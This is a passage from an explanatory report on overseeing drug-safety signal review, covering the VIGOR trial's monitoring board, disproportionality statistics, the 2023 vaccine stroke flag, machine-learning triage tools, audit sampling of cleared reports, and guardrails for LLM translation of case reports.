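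Merck wanted to wait and combine the results with those of other trials. The board's chair, the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt, pressed for an immediate analysis. They agreed that Merck's first analysis would include only events reported by 10 February 2000, at least a month before the last patient left the trial. In December 2005, the *New England Journal of Medicine* editors Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen published an expression of concern reporting that three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group, were missing from the data they had received. The trial's researchers replied that they had set the cut-off in advance. The editors answered that it appeared to have been chosen shortly before the trial ended, and that it fell a month before the cut-off for stomach and bowel events.

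The imbalance remained after experts adjudicated the cases. An archived slide, *VIGOR Serious CV thrombotic events Three Different Endpoints*, shows that investigators reported serious clotting events in 64 patients on rofecoxib and 32 on naproxen. After adjudication, the counts were 45 and 19.

In a financial disclosure form dated 7 February 2000, two months after the board's last vote, Weinblatt reported that he and his wife owned $72,975 of Merck stock. On 15 February he agreed to a new consulting contract with Merck, worth $60,000 for 12 days' work over two years. He signed it on 6 March, while some patients were still taking their trial drugs. *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest* (2006), a blog post that quotes NPR's original report at length, adds that a Merck employee attended the board's private deliberations and wrote its minutes.

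Weinblatt told NPR that he had exercised independent medical judgement throughout, and that the board had finished its task before his advisory work began. A Merck lawyer denied that the employee's presence had stifled discussion. Ted Mayer, another Merck lawyer, argued in a published response to the *BMJ* article *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007) that the board's specialists suited a trial of stomach and bowel safety in people with arthritis.

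The board defended itself on scientific grounds, telling NPR that it couldn't determine whether rofecoxib was causing heart problems, naproxen was preventing them as aspirin does, or both. The uncertainty was real, because the trial had no placebo arm. But Berman quotes an FDA reviewer, Shari Targum, who found in 2001 that no prospective placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported the theory that it protects the heart. She also concluded that naproxen would be the preferred drug for cardiovascular safety whatever the mechanism. Her second point seems the stronger one for patients in the rofecoxib arm, who could have been taking naproxen instead.

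None of this proves that money influenced the vote. The lack of a cardiologist, the missing placebo arm and the encouraging ulcer results could explain the vote without bad faith. Three outside experts told NPR, with hindsight, that the board should have stopped the trial early. A later board had an easier comparison to make because its trial, which tested rofecoxib for preventing colon polyps, included a placebo group. That board recommended ending the trial because of a significant increase in cardiovascular events, and Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004 (Nissen 2006, *ADAPT*).

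Human monitoring failed in VIGOR. The board already had the cardiovascular figures, so a more sensitive screening tool would have added little. The board would have benefited more from a cardiologist, a chair with no stake in the company, private deliberations without a sponsor's employee, and the power to require the analysis instead of negotiating over it.

### Should dismissing a concern need more approvals than raising one?

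The VIGOR trial's board voted as a group, so requiring more votes does not guarantee a sound decision. Extra votes also take time, and the delay depends on which decisions need them.

Suppose a department receives 1,000 flags a year and 40 of them deserve investigation. A single reviewer wrongly dismisses 4 of the 40 and rightly dismisses 900 of the rest. She opens investigations into the remaining 96 flags, of which 36 deserve it. If a second person spends 15 minutes on each of the 904 dismissals and catches half of the mistakes, the department recovers two of the flags it should have investigated, after 226 hours of work.

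It could limit second approval to dismissals involving new drugs or life-threatening events. If there are 200 of these and they include three of the four mistakes, the second reviewer spends 50 hours and catches one or two. That is about 33 hours for each mistake caught, compared with 113 under the blanket rule.

Suppose the department instead requires a second approval to open an investigation. The second reviewer rejects 30 of the 60 needless investigations, which saves 240 hours at eight hours each. But if she also rejects one in ten of the worthwhile ones, the department loses three or four more real concerns, which roughly doubles its misses. The hours saved are easy to count, which may be why managers find this rule tempting.

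It is better by default to let one person open an assessment and to require a second approval for dismissals where a mistake could do serious harm. The second reviewer should record her own view before she sees the first reviewer's reasons, or she may simply agree. Each reviewer also needs to know that she is personally answerable, because requiring two signatures can lead to the shared neglect that Gaube and colleagues found in their hiring example.

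This default applies to internal assessments. A public warning can lead people to stop taking a medicine they need, and halting a trial can deprive patients of a useful treatment, so these steps should usually have wider agreement. But when patients face an immediate hazard, the person with the power to act should do so and seek agreement afterwards.

### A completed override record

Anyone who later reviews a dismissal needs to know what information the first reviewer had. The invented record below concerns the jaundice reports from the first section.

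| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Dismissed a flag |
| System version | Screening tool 4.2, rules of 1 September 2026, data to 31 October 2026 |
| Output | Jaundice with the new blood-pressure tablet: 14 reports against 5 expected, a ratio of 2.8; the threshold is 2 |
| Evidence seen | Full text of all 14 reports; liver tests for 9 patients |
| Evidence missing | Liver tests for 5 patients; hospital letters requested for 2 |
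| Reason | 11 patients were also taking an antibiotic known to damage the liver; 1 had gallstones and 1 had viral hepatitis; 1 case remains unexplained |
| Person and authority | A. Moreau, safety physician, under the signal procedure; no financial interest in the drug |
| Second approval | B. Okafor, who read the reports before seeing the reason above; agreed |
| Time | Opened 3 November 2026, 10:05; closed 14:40 |
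| Review date | 2 February 2027, or on the next jaundice report without the antibiotic |

An auditor can check the explanation that an antibiotic caused the jaundice. If a hospital letter shows that several of the 11 patients started the antibiotic after their jaundice appeared, the explanation fails and the flag should be reopened. A reason such as "not drug-related" would give the auditor nothing to check. The record should also note which liver tests are missing, because that helps the auditor judge the explanation.

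The version matters because vendors update their software. CIOMS includes traceability and version control in its guidance on governance. If Moreau records only the tool's name, someone who runs it again in February may get a different ratio without knowing whether the reports or the formula changed. The department should also keep a copy of the data as she saw it, because merging duplicates later could turn 14 reports into 12.

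When a reviewer raises a concern that the system missed, she can use the same form, enter "no flag" as the system's output, and add how she found the concern. The person who made the decision should write the reason herself, and the software should lock the entry so that later corrections appear as dated additions. For a data monitoring committee, someone independent of the sponsor should write the minutes of closed sessions.

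## Dismissing or raising a signal about a marketed drug

The completed record above gives a ratio of 2.8 for jaundice, above the threshold of 2. Anyone auditing that dismissal needs to know how the software calculates the ratio and how few reports can move it across the threshold.

### How the software measures over-reporting

Disproportionality analysis sorts every report in a database into four groups, based on whether the report concerns the drug and whether it describes the event. In a hypothetical database of a million reports, 600 concern the drug, and 12 of those describe the event.

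| | Reports of the event | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | a = 12 | b = 588 | 600 |
| All other drugs | c = 2,000 | d = 997,400 | 999,400 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares two shares. The event accounts for 2% of the reports on the drug and 0.2% of the reports on other drugs:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 10.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead, and for a rare event it comes out almost the same:

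ROR = (a × d) ÷ (b × c) = 10.2

Twelve reports could pile up partly by chance, so the software also calculates a 95% confidence interval around the ratio:

95% limits = ROR × e^(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)) = 5.7 and 18.1

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smallest of the four counts, which is 12 here. Its reciprocal, 1/12, makes up 97% of the sum under the square root, so the other 999,988 reports hardly affect the width of the interval.

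The information component (IC) compares the 12 reports with the number to expect if the drug and the event had nothing to do with each other. That number is 600 × 2,012 ÷ 1,000,000, or about 1.2:

IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)] = 2.9

An IC of zero means no excess, and each additional unit means a doubling. The added halves stop tiny counts from producing huge scores. A single report where the database predicts 0.01 is a hundredfold excess, but its IC is only 1.6, or about threefold. The usual rule flags a pair when the lower 95% limit of the IC is above zero. For the pair discussed here, that limit is about 1.9.

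None of these numbers measures risk, because 600 is the number of reports, not the number of people who took the drug. An ROR of 10 therefore doesn't mean the drug makes the event ten times as likely. The ratio can also rise because people report fewer of the drug's other side effects.

Organisations set their own thresholds for flagging a signal. EMA tested a rule that flags a drug-event pair when there are at least three reports and the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is above 1. The drug company Bayer requires at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value (a measure of departure from chance) of at least 4, according to *Supervised Machine Learning-Based Decision Support for Signal Validation Classification* (Imran, Bhatti and colleagues, 2022).

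Now suppose a reviewer finds that several of the 12 reports describe the same patient.

| Reports left after merging | ROR | 95% limits | IC (lower limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10.2 | 5.7 to 18.1 | 2.9 (1.9) |
| 4 | 3.4 | 1.3 to 9.1 | 1.4 (−0.3) |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.8 to 7.9 | 1.1 (−1.0) |

If 9 of the 12 reports are duplicates, the lower confidence limit of the reporting odds ratio (ROR) drops below 1, and a rule that requires a limit above 1 no longer flags the pair. If the reviewer mistook even one different patient's report for a duplicate, four reports remain. The ROR rule would then still flag the pair, but the information component (IC) rule wouldn't.

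The three remaining reports don't rule out an association either, since the interval still extends to nearly 8. The reviewer should therefore record the reason for closing this flag as "too little evidence so far" rather than "no association".

### Grounds for dismissal and how each one goes wrong

The software makes so many comparisons that it flags many drug-event pairs by chance. If 100,000 pairs had no connection, a rule based on the lower 95% limit would still flag about 2,500 of them, or fewer if most of the counts were very small. Reviewers therefore need grounds for dismissing flags quickly, and they typically make a different mistake with each.

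The quickest reason to dismiss a signal is that the effect is already known. The reviewer opens the product information, finds the event listed and closes the flag. But checking only the name of the event can miss reports that it is more severe, more frequent or occurring in a different kind of patient. Doctors have known for decades that clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells, so a reviewer who matched only the event term would have closed a flag for it. EMA reports that in 2025 PRAC assessed a new aspect of that risk, which led to new product information and a letter to health professionals.

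Duplicate reports are the next ground for dismissing a signal, and the table shows how much can depend on one merger. Reports from the same clinic on the same day about women in their seventies may be a cluster of real cases, even if they look like copies. Before merging them, the reviewer should look for something that only one patient could have, such as a particular sequence of laboratory results. Software that proposes mergers can also mistake separate cases for duplicates, on a much larger scale.

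Sometimes the illness is a likelier cause of the event than the drug, a problem pharmacologists call confounding by indication. A reviewer can test for it by comparing the drug with other treatments for the same disease. Suppose those treatments have 20,000 reports between them, and 360 describe the event. The share is 1.8%, close to the drug's 2%, and the ROR falls from 10.2 to about 1.1, which suggests that the disease is the likelier cause.

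This comparison fails if the other treatments cause the event too. In 2025 PRAC assessed skin reactions around tattoos in people taking any of six related cancer drugs, and the review led to new product information. Comparing one of the six with the other five could have hidden the excess. It is safer to run the comparison twice, once against treatments that work the same way and once against treatments that don't.

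A related problem is channelling, in which doctors give a new drug mainly to patients who are already in worse health. The review *Drug-induced adverse events in modern pharmacotherapy* (2026) lists channelling, publicity and duplicate reports among the things that can inflate flags when experts don't check them.

Publicity prompts reports that people would not otherwise have sent. To check for this, the reviewer can compare the date of each event with the date of its report. If eight of the 12 reports arrived in the fortnight after a television programme but describe events from the previous three years, the surge reflects an increase in reporting rather than in harm. Discarding those eight reports would be a mistake, because a programme can also prompt people to report real reactions. The four earlier reports are worth testing separately, and as the table shows, four would still be enough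 for a flag under the ROR rule.

Safety experts at Bayer choose among five reasons for rejecting a flag, and the vaguest is "medical judgment". In a three-month trial by Imran and colleagues in 2021, experts gave this reason for 94 of 133 flags. Many of those judgements may have been excellent, but nobody can check them later from the category alone. A department that keeps such a category should at least require reviewers to state their judgement in a sentence.

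### Masking, and concerns that no flag raises

Reports about other drugs can also prevent a flag from appearing, an effect called masking. Suppose a mass vaccination campaign adds 500,000 reports to the invented database, and 20,000 of them describe the event. The event still appears in 12 of the drug's 600 reports, but it is now much more common in the comparison group. The drug's ROR therefore drops from 10.2 to 1.4, with a lower limit of about 0.8. The software no longer flags the pair, so the reviewer has no flag to assess.

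COVID-19 vaccines raised this problem for EMA. Its working group on signal detection methods found that the effect can be significant in small databases and is more moderate in large ones, according to Zaccaria's *SMART Methods Working Group*. The group's remedies were to identify the events most affected and to leave the vaccines out of the comparison. In the example, leaving the product out restores the ROR to 10.2. This is a form of redirecting. Because it can create flags as well as uncover them, the department should keep the results both with and without the product.

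Thresholds also keep the software from flagging some concerns. The reviewer in the first section had two reports of bone-marrow failure for a rarely used drug. If the drug has only 40 reports in total and the event is as rare elsewhere as in the table above, the ROR is 26 and its lower limit is above 6. The only reason the software raises no flag is that the rule requires three reports. The reviewer should read both cases in full. If one patient's blood count recovered after she stopped the drug and fell again when she restarted it, that report may be more persuasive than a dozen with little detail.

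Concerns also come from outside the database. Scientific literature supplied 27% of the potential signals that EMA reviewed in 2025, up from 22% the year before, and other regulators supplied 4%. Of the 60 signals that PRAC assessed, about nine had no EudraVigilance data in their evidence. Statistics on single drugs tend to miss interactions between drugs. Zaccaria reports that literature remains the key source for these interactions, partly because reporters often code them under a general term that gives little information about the mechanism.

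A reviewer who raises a concern without a statistical flag has no ratio to cite, so her note needs to describe the best-documented patients, the plausible mechanism, the absence of the event from the product information, and the result that would make her drop the concern. EMA's guidance on statistical screening, *GVP Module IX Addendum I*, recommends that the criteria for selecting drug-event pairs be objective where possible. That is sensible for routine screening, but it shouldn't stop a reviewer from opening an assessment based on two good case histories.

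Since the EU ended its screening pilot, companies no longer have to send regulators standalone notifications of signals they have validated. EMA still has a procedure for notifying emerging safety issues. It planned to revise its signal guideline during 2026 to reflect the change.

### When a dismissed pair should come back

A reviewer dismisses a signal based on the evidence available that day, but new reports keep arriving. If the software raised the same drug-event pair every month, reviewers would soon stop reading the alerts, but if it never raised the pair again, a wrong dismissal would be permanent.

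Under Bayer's rule, a dismissed drug-event pair returns for review only if it still meets the flag criteria and the event's share of all reports on the drug has risen by at least half since the last review. In the worked example, the share was 2% at dismissal, so it must reach 3% before the pair can return.

This rule catches a sudden change but can miss a steady one. Suppose sales grow until the drug has 3,000 reports, of which 60 describe the event. The share is still 2%, so the pair stays closed, although five times as many patients have reported the event and the lower limit of the ROR has risen from 5.7 to 7.9. Each new dismissal also raises the threshold, so a pair dismissed again at 3% won't return until the share reaches 4.5%.

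GSK, another drug company, once had a stricter rule for trends. It raised a trend alert only if the lower limit of its own disproportionality score exceeded both the upper limit from six months earlier and a fixed threshold. The company had switched this rule off by the time it built the latest version of its triage software, which Ciccarelli, Mahaux and colleagues (2026) describe in *Optimising Pharmacovigilance Efficiency with MLIT (Machine Learning for Intelligent Triage)*.

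A percentage rule works better as one trigger among several. The department could also reopen a pair when the number of reports doubles, when a patient dies, or on a fixed date. The most useful trigger is based on the reason for the dismissal. Moreau blamed an antibiotic for the jaundice, so under her record the flag reopens at the next jaundice report from a patient who wasn't taking that antibiotic. Someone who dismissed a flag as the result of publicity could ask for another review if reports were still arriving six months after the programme.

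### The stroke flag for Pfizer's bivalent vaccine

In January 2023 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the FDA had to decide in public what to do about a flag they doubted. The flag came from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which covers the health records of about 12.5 million people at nine care organisations. The system counts the people vaccinated, so it can compare rates of illness directly instead of relying on each illness's share of reports.

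Each week, analysts compared people who were 1 to 21 days past their booster with similar people who were 22 to 42 days past theirs. The system raised a flag if the first group had more events and the one-sided p-value was below 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce an excess at least that large less than 1% of the time. Shimabukuro and Klein (2023) presented the results to the FDA's vaccine advisers on 26 January in *COVID-19 mRNA bivalent booster vaccine safety*. People aged 65 and over who had received Pfizer's booster had 130 ischaemic strokes (those caused by a blocked vessel) in the earlier period and 92 in the later one. The adjusted rate ratio was 1.47 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.95, p = 0.005).

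The flag had persisted for seven weeks, although the ratio had fallen from 1.92. But stroke alone required four tests, because the analysts were monitoring two vaccines in two age groups. With four tests at that threshold, the chance of at least one false flag in a single week is about 4%, and the analysts were also testing other outcomes.

In the follow-up, analysts instead compared boosted people with people who were eligible for the booster but hadn't had it. In the first three weeks after the booster, the stroke rate was about the same in both groups, with a ratio of 1.07 (0.89 to 1.28). In the next three weeks, the rate was lower among boosted people, with a ratio of 0.76 (0.60 to 0.95). Dividing 1.07 by 0.76 gives 1.41, which is close to the ratio that triggered the original signal. Most of the apparent excess therefore came from an unusually low stroke rate in the later comparison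 period.

The vaccine is unlikely to have caused the later 24% shortfall by bringing forward strokes that would have happened anyway, because a 7% excess is too small to explain it, though the intervals are wide enough to leave some doubt. The monitoring protocol had already listed other comparison groups among the steps for investigating a flag. The analysts therefore didn't invent the test after seeing the result, although choosing a new group could look like a search for one that made the flag disappear.

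The signal was harder to dismiss among people who had received a high-dose or adjuvanted flu vaccine on the same day. They had 40 strokes in the earlier period and 20 in the later one, a ratio of 2.00. Without a flu vaccine, the counts were 60 and 58. Based on rates in unboosted people, the flu-vaccine group would have had about 34.5 strokes in each period, so the later period's shortfall of 14.5 was again larger than the earlier period's excess of 5.5. The numbers were small, and the analysts had looked at this subgroup only after the flag appeared.

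A review of 24 patients' charts at one site confirmed 22 of the strokes or brief stroke-like attacks, which ruled out bad coding as the main explanation there. Fourteen of the 22 patients had received a flu vaccine on the same day.

CDC kept recommending both vaccines. It continued the weekly monitoring, considered extending the chart review to all sites, and began studies with the FDA on giving the two vaccines together. In a later update, the FDA (2023) stated that other monitoring systems hadn't found the same pattern, that the finding had weakened as data accumulated, and that the evidence didn't support a safety issue. CDC was still updating its vaccine advisers in April (Shimabukuro, *mRNA COVID-19 bivalent booster vaccine safety update*, 2023).

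The decision to keep vaccinating looks sound given what the agencies knew, because the excess nearly vanished against a reasonable comparison group and they kept the question open. They handled the announcement less well. According to Pink Sheet's *Reassuring Safety Inquiry But Botched Comms Leads To Mixed Headlines*, the flag had appeared in late November, but the agencies' statement of 13 January left out that date and the number of strokes, both of which were in the *Washington Post*. People relying on the agencies' own information couldn't judge the override until the fuller presentation nearly two weeks later.

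### Why EMA's figures don't give a false-alarm rate

Only 33 (2.7%) of the 1,201 potential signals that EMA reviewed in 2025 went on to PRAC, but the rest were not necessarily false alarms.

A reviewer at EMA may close a potential signal without validating it because the product information already lists the effect. In that case the software correctly flagged an effect that was already known, so a closure doesn't always mean a false alarm. Another 274 potential signals had no verdict by the end of the year.

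The 1,201 is also not a count of the software's flags, since it leaves out the pairs that reviewers passed over on a first look and includes concerns from other sources. Dividing PRAC's 60 confirmed signals by 1,201 would be even worse, because 27 of the 60 came from national agencies. Even PRAC's decisions don't settle the matter, because it decided that routine monitoring was enough for 12 of the 60 signals, which means it saw no need for a new warning yet.

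To measure the software's actual false-alarm rate, investigators need drug-event pairs in which the drug is known not to cause the event, and must count how many of them the software flags. Known side effects are fairly easy to collect from product information, but proof that a drug does not cause an event is much scarcer.

The earlier figures have the same limits. *EMA* (Mezher, 2019), a news article on the agency's own review, covers PRAC's first six years after the EU reformed its drug-safety law in 2012. In that time the EU network reviewed more than 26,000 potential signals, validated 563 and confirmed 465. The 26,000 covers the whole network, so it isn't comparable with EMA's 1,201, but the confirmed signals are comparable and averaged about 78 a year, against 60 in 2025. More than half of PRAC's recommendations in the early period led to changes in product information. In 2025 the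 share was 26 of the 60 confirmed signals, or 26 of the 39 that PRAC had finished assessing.

EMA's count of potential signals fell from 1,888 in 2020 to 1,201 in 2025. Better screening could explain the drop, but so could reviewers dismissing more at first glance. To tell the two apart, EMA would need someone to review a sample of the drug-event pairs that were not counted.

### Software that predicts the reviewer's verdict

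Imran and colleagues tested whether a model could predict how Bayer's experts would classify a flag. They trained it on past flags, the experts' decisions and the underlying case reports. From February to April 2021 they showed its predictions to the experts for six products. The experts' classification matched the prediction for 112 of 133 flags, or 84%.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answered "medical judgment" would have matched 71%. The model did better on pairs that experts had reviewed before (90%) than on new ones (72%). For previously reviewed pairs, its most informative inputs were the earlier verdicts, and much of its success therefore came from predicting that experts would repeat them.

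The study couldn't show whether the model would recognise a real signal. The experts found none during the three months, and the model misclassified the only one in the earlier test data. Imran and colleagues acknowledged this and planned to train the model on more products. The experts also saw each prediction before they decided. They described it as a second opinion that made them think harder when they disagreed with it, but the design can't rule out automation bias when they agreed.

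The study is now mainly of historical interest, and GSK's later work is much larger. Ciccarelli and colleagues trained their drug model on 15,393 past decisions and about 2.9 million case reports. Reviewers used it for 17 marketed drugs from April to July 2025. They closed 84% of 1,488 alerts with the model's top-ranked decision, but only 57% of the 75 alerts that were appearing for the first time.

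In a test on past data, the model ranked "merits further investigation" first for 21 of the 30 alerts that reviewers had investigated, and wrongly did so for 18 others. Two of the nine it missed were clerical mistakes, and the company investigated the other seven without validating a signal. During the four months of live use, reviewers opened two investigations. The model had not ranked "merits further investigation" first for either, though neither turned out to need a new warning. The misses did no visible harm, but these results include too few validated signals to show how the model would handle an important one.

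The model did catch mistakes by the reviewers, who had closed three alerts as having insufficient information, although each drug-event pair had at least 84 case reports, only one or two of them new. The model strongly favoured the earlier decision that other factors explained the event, and the safety teams confirmed that changing that decision was a human error. Participants estimated that the tool saved about 27% of their triage time, or roughly ten hours in all.

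These results suggest using such a model differently for old and new pairs. For a pair that reviewers have closed several times, a prediction can save time and reveal an accidental change of mind. For a new pair, the reviewer should record a view before seeing the prediction, because the model is least reliable on new pairs and will later train on any wrong dismissal. Someone who can't see the earlier verdicts should also occasionally review pairs that have been closed repeatedly, or the model and the reviewers may keep reinforcing the same mistake.

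### EMA's new signal tools

In December 2025 EMA introduced two systems, PV Signal and PV Reports, for its own staff and a limited number of users at national agencies. The first release covers the core work of detecting and validating signals, including producing the regular screening outputs. EMA planned to add functions and extend the systems to all national agencies during 2026. The HMA/EMA Network Data Steering Group's *NDSG workplan 2026-2028* (2026) scheduled the rollout of new signal detection capabilities for the second quarter of 2026, and similar tools for screening reports from clinical trials for the second quarter of 2027.

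The workplan lists both under data analytics, although it has a separate workstream for AI. A flag from the new system may well come from a ratio like the one in the table above rather than from a learning model. If so, a reviewer can recalculate it by hand.

EMA is also working on tools that better fit the AI label. Zaccaria lists projects that search the literature for signals (ERATO), extract data on known side effects (EurEKA) and help decide whether a case report meets the definition of a condition (AERGIA). EMA's annual report describes automatic literature review, the reference dataset of side effects and automatic case adjudication as pilots. The literature tool deserves the closest checking, because more than a quarter of EMA's potential signals now come from publications, and if the software sets an article aside, there may be no flag for anyone to override.

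Another project, MNEMOSiNE, draws on the records of about 27,000 signals that EMA has reviewed. EMA staff have used it to study past signals about drug interactions. A reviewer could use such an archive to find out why a colleague dismissed the same drug-event pair years earlier and whether that reason still holds, though she would do better to read the new cases first.

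## Checking AI that screens individual reports

A person overseeing software that screens case reports is in a worse position than someone who dismisses a flag she has seen, because the software's most harmful mistakes are in reports it never shows her. She can override those mistakes only by searching material that the software has treated as finished. Where she needs to search depends on the software's task, since triage software and summary-writing software lose reports in different ways.

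### What each task can hide

Triage software ranks reports, so its errors look like delays. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive each day and reviewers have time for the top 300. A report ranked 700th stays in the queue, and the next morning the software ranks another 300 reports above it. If this continues, nobody will read the report, but the log will still list it as pending.

Some of these tools prioritise the reports that are most informative for judging causality. This is sensible, but the earliest reports of a new reaction may be short and incomplete. According to slides the FDA (2025) presented at a statistics workshop, 44% of its reports gave no patient age in 2018, up from 22% in 2002. A tool that rewards completeness would rank many of those reports lower, including some about children. Setting a maximum waiting time and reading a few reports from the bottom of the queue every day would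 each fix part of this problem.

Seriousness classifiers label a case serious if it involves death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. Errors involving follow-up reports are easy to overlook. For example, a clinic might report a rash on Monday, which the software correctly labels non-serious, and then mention intensive care in a second letter on Friday. If the software classifies only the first version, the case stays labeled non-serious. Anyone checking cleared cases should therefore read the latest version of each and deliberately include cases that received follow-up.

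Duplicate removal can erase a flag, as happened with the merged reports in the previous section. The FDA runs its own algorithm on every past and incoming drug report, according to a 2024 inventory entry from its parent department, HHS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Deduplication Algorithm for Classification of Duplicate Reports*. The algorithm extracts clinical details from the narrative, combines them with the structured fields and estimates how likely it is that two reports describe the same case. In such matching, a shared date of birth counts for much more than a shared sex, because any patient is the same sex as about half of the others. HHS classed the algorithm as neither rights-impacting nor safety-impacting, which is hard to reconcile with its purpose of cleaning the data before the FDA screens them for signals. Reviewers checking such a tool should concentrate on pairs that only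 just qualified as duplicates, since most mergers in a random sample will be easy cases.

Coding errors cause reports to be counted under the wrong term. Wu and colleagues cite ALIGN, a language-model system built for old trial data, which proposes several MedDRA terms, evaluates its own choice and is right 87% to 90% of the time. Suppose a drug has exactly three reports of a rare reaction, and the screening rule requires three. At 88% accuracy, the chance that all three are coded correctly is 0.88³, or 68%, so the software would miss about a third of such drug-reaction pairs. This estimate is rough because a wrong code often lands on a neighbouring term, where a broader search would find it, and because software can also miscode the same phrase every time and lose all three reports together.

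*Enhancing adverse drug reaction data quality in Canada* describes software that standardises drug names in Canadian reports. The software can't match a product that is missing from its reference dictionaries, and newer and foreign products are the most likely to be missing. A person should therefore review the unmatched names every week, even if they make up a tiny share of the total.

Wu and colleagues warn that a summary can read well and still omit an important clinical detail or overstate the case for causation. *Confident but unsupported*, an August 2026 audit of language models on drug-induced liver injury, describes two related faults. A model can cite genuine records for conclusions they don't fully support, or it can treat the absence of evidence as reassurance. "No other cause was found" and "nobody tested for other causes" are easy to confuse in a summary, but a reviewer would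 draw opposite conclusions from them.

To find an omission, the reviewer has to open the source and check a few facts chosen beforehand, such as when each drug was started and stopped, what happened after the patient stopped taking it, and which tests are missing. A tool can also lead her back to the source. The FDA's InfoViP, which the regulatory affairs society RAPS has described, extracts clinical concepts from each report and arranges them on a timeline, where an antibiotic stopped on the same day as the blood-pressure tablet would be hard to overlook.

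### Sampling the reports nobody read

Suppose the software clears 100,000 reports in a year. A team reads a random 300 of them in full and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of drawing 300 clean reports would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

An error-free sample of 300 is therefore compatible with about 1,000 misses in the 100,000. When the team finds no errors, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of reports read, so the team would have to read about 3,000 reports to lower it to 0.1%. The total number of cleared reports hardly matters unless the team reads a large share of them, so an error-free sample of 300 gives the same 1% limit for 10,000 cleared reports as for a million.

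The limit rises if the team finds errors. The last three columns show how many misses there could still be per 100,000 cleared reports, given the result.

| Reports read | Hours, at five minutes each | No errors found | One error found | Three errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 2,600 |
| 1,000 | 83 | 300 | 470 | 770 |
| 3,000 | 250 | 100 | 160 | 260 |

These are upper limits, and the real rate of misses may be far lower. But they hold only if the readers notice every error. If the readers notice nine in ten, the limit after 300 clean reports rises from 1% to 1.1%.

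A classifier can miss a large share of serious cases even if few of the reports it clears are errors. Suppose 0.5% of the 100,000 cleared reports are wrong, so the software missed 500 serious cases. If it passed another 9,500 serious cases to reviewers, it missed 5% of the total, but if it passed on only 500, it missed half. The team should report the share of serious cases missed alongside the error rate, because that share is closer to what a patient would care about.

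The sample also has to cover everything the software kept from human review, including documents it rejected at intake and reports it removed as duplicates, which a list of "cleared" reports may leave out. Reviewers should work from the original documents and preferably not know which reports the software cleared. The simplest way to hide this is to mix in reports the software sent on for human review. The same batch can include seeded errors to test the reviewers.

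In a purely random sample, reviewers spend most of their time on reports where a miss would do little harm. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 reports concern drugs launched in the past two years. A random sample of 3,000 would include about 150 of them. If reviewers found no misses in those 150, the upper limit for new drugs would still be 100 misses. If they instead read 1,500 reports on new drugs and 1,500 on the rest, and again found no misses, the limit would fall to 10 for new drugs and rise from 100 to 190 for the other 95,000 reports. That looks like a good trade for most departments.

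If the team samples some groups of reports more heavily than others, it needs to weight the results when combining them. Suppose it finds 15 errors among 1,500 reports on new drugs and 3 among 1,500 other reports. The raw error rate is 18 in 3,000, or 0.6%, but new drugs account for only 5,000 of the 100,000 cleared reports. Applying each group's error rate to all its cleared reports gives an estimated 50 errors for new drugs and 190 for the rest, a total of 240 in 100,000, or 0.24%.

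Severe events and reports in languages the software has seldom handled justify heavier sampling for the same reason new drugs do. A new software version also justifies it for a while. If the new version is wrong in 1% of the reports it clears, a team that reads 300 of the first ones has a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

For very rare events, random sampling is not useful. If five of the 100,000 cleared reports describe bone-marrow failure, a random sample of 3,000 has a 14% chance of containing at least one of them. It is better to search the text of all 100,000 for words such as "marrow" and "transfusion" and read every match.

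When the team finds an error, finding similar errors and preventing new ones matter more than correcting that one report. For example, if the software wrongly cleared a Portuguese report because it didn't recognise "internado" (admitted to hospital), someone should search every cleared Portuguese report for that word. Until the search is finished, the head of drug safety could have the software send all Portuguese reports to a person.

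### Guardrails that send an output to a person

Sampling finds errors after the software has made them. A guardrail is a check around a language model that tries to stop an error from going further by blocking the output or sending it to a reviewer. Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, tested three guardrails on a model that turned Japanese case reports into English narratives. The drug company GSK funded the study and employed many of the researchers. *Scientific Reports* published it in July 2025 as *The need for guardrails with large language models in pharmacovigilance*.

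The researchers trained a multilingual model, mT5-XL, on 131,037 of GSK's case reports in four languages and on 40,000 ordinary translation pairs. Drug-safety experts then assessed its English translations of 210 Japanese reports. Two experts read each translation, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. They judged only 73 clinically accurate. They found a wrong drug name or other wrong drug information in 127, and a wrong or missing event or outcome in 149. (The text of the preprint gives slightly lower percentages than its table, for example 66% instead of 71% for events.) Bilingual experts also compared the human translations that the model had learned from with the Japanese originals, and found that only 29 of the 210 had nothing missing or added.

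Newer models translate much better, so these error rates are of little use in predicting how a system bought in late 2026 would perform. The guardrails are still worth studying because two of them could be added to almost any model.

One guardrail uses GSK's drug dictionary to compare every drug named in the Japanese report with those in the English version, treating a brand name and its generic name as the same drug. If a drug appears in only one text, the case leaves the normal process and goes to a person or a correction program. Hakim and colleagues call an invented drug name a "never event", a medical term for a serious error that proper safeguards should always prevent. They want the guardrail to act before any human review, since a reviewer who corrects an invented detail may later remember it as true.

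In a random 20 of the 210 cases, the guardrail caught every drug name that the model had made up. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if each case had contained one invented name, catching all 20 would be compatible with a true catch rate of 86%. The guardrail missed some misspelled names, typically when the same translation also contained the correct spelling. Its version for adverse events, which relied on MedDRA, left many terms unmatched even in the human translations. A department that sent every such mismatch to a reviewer could have to review most of its cases.

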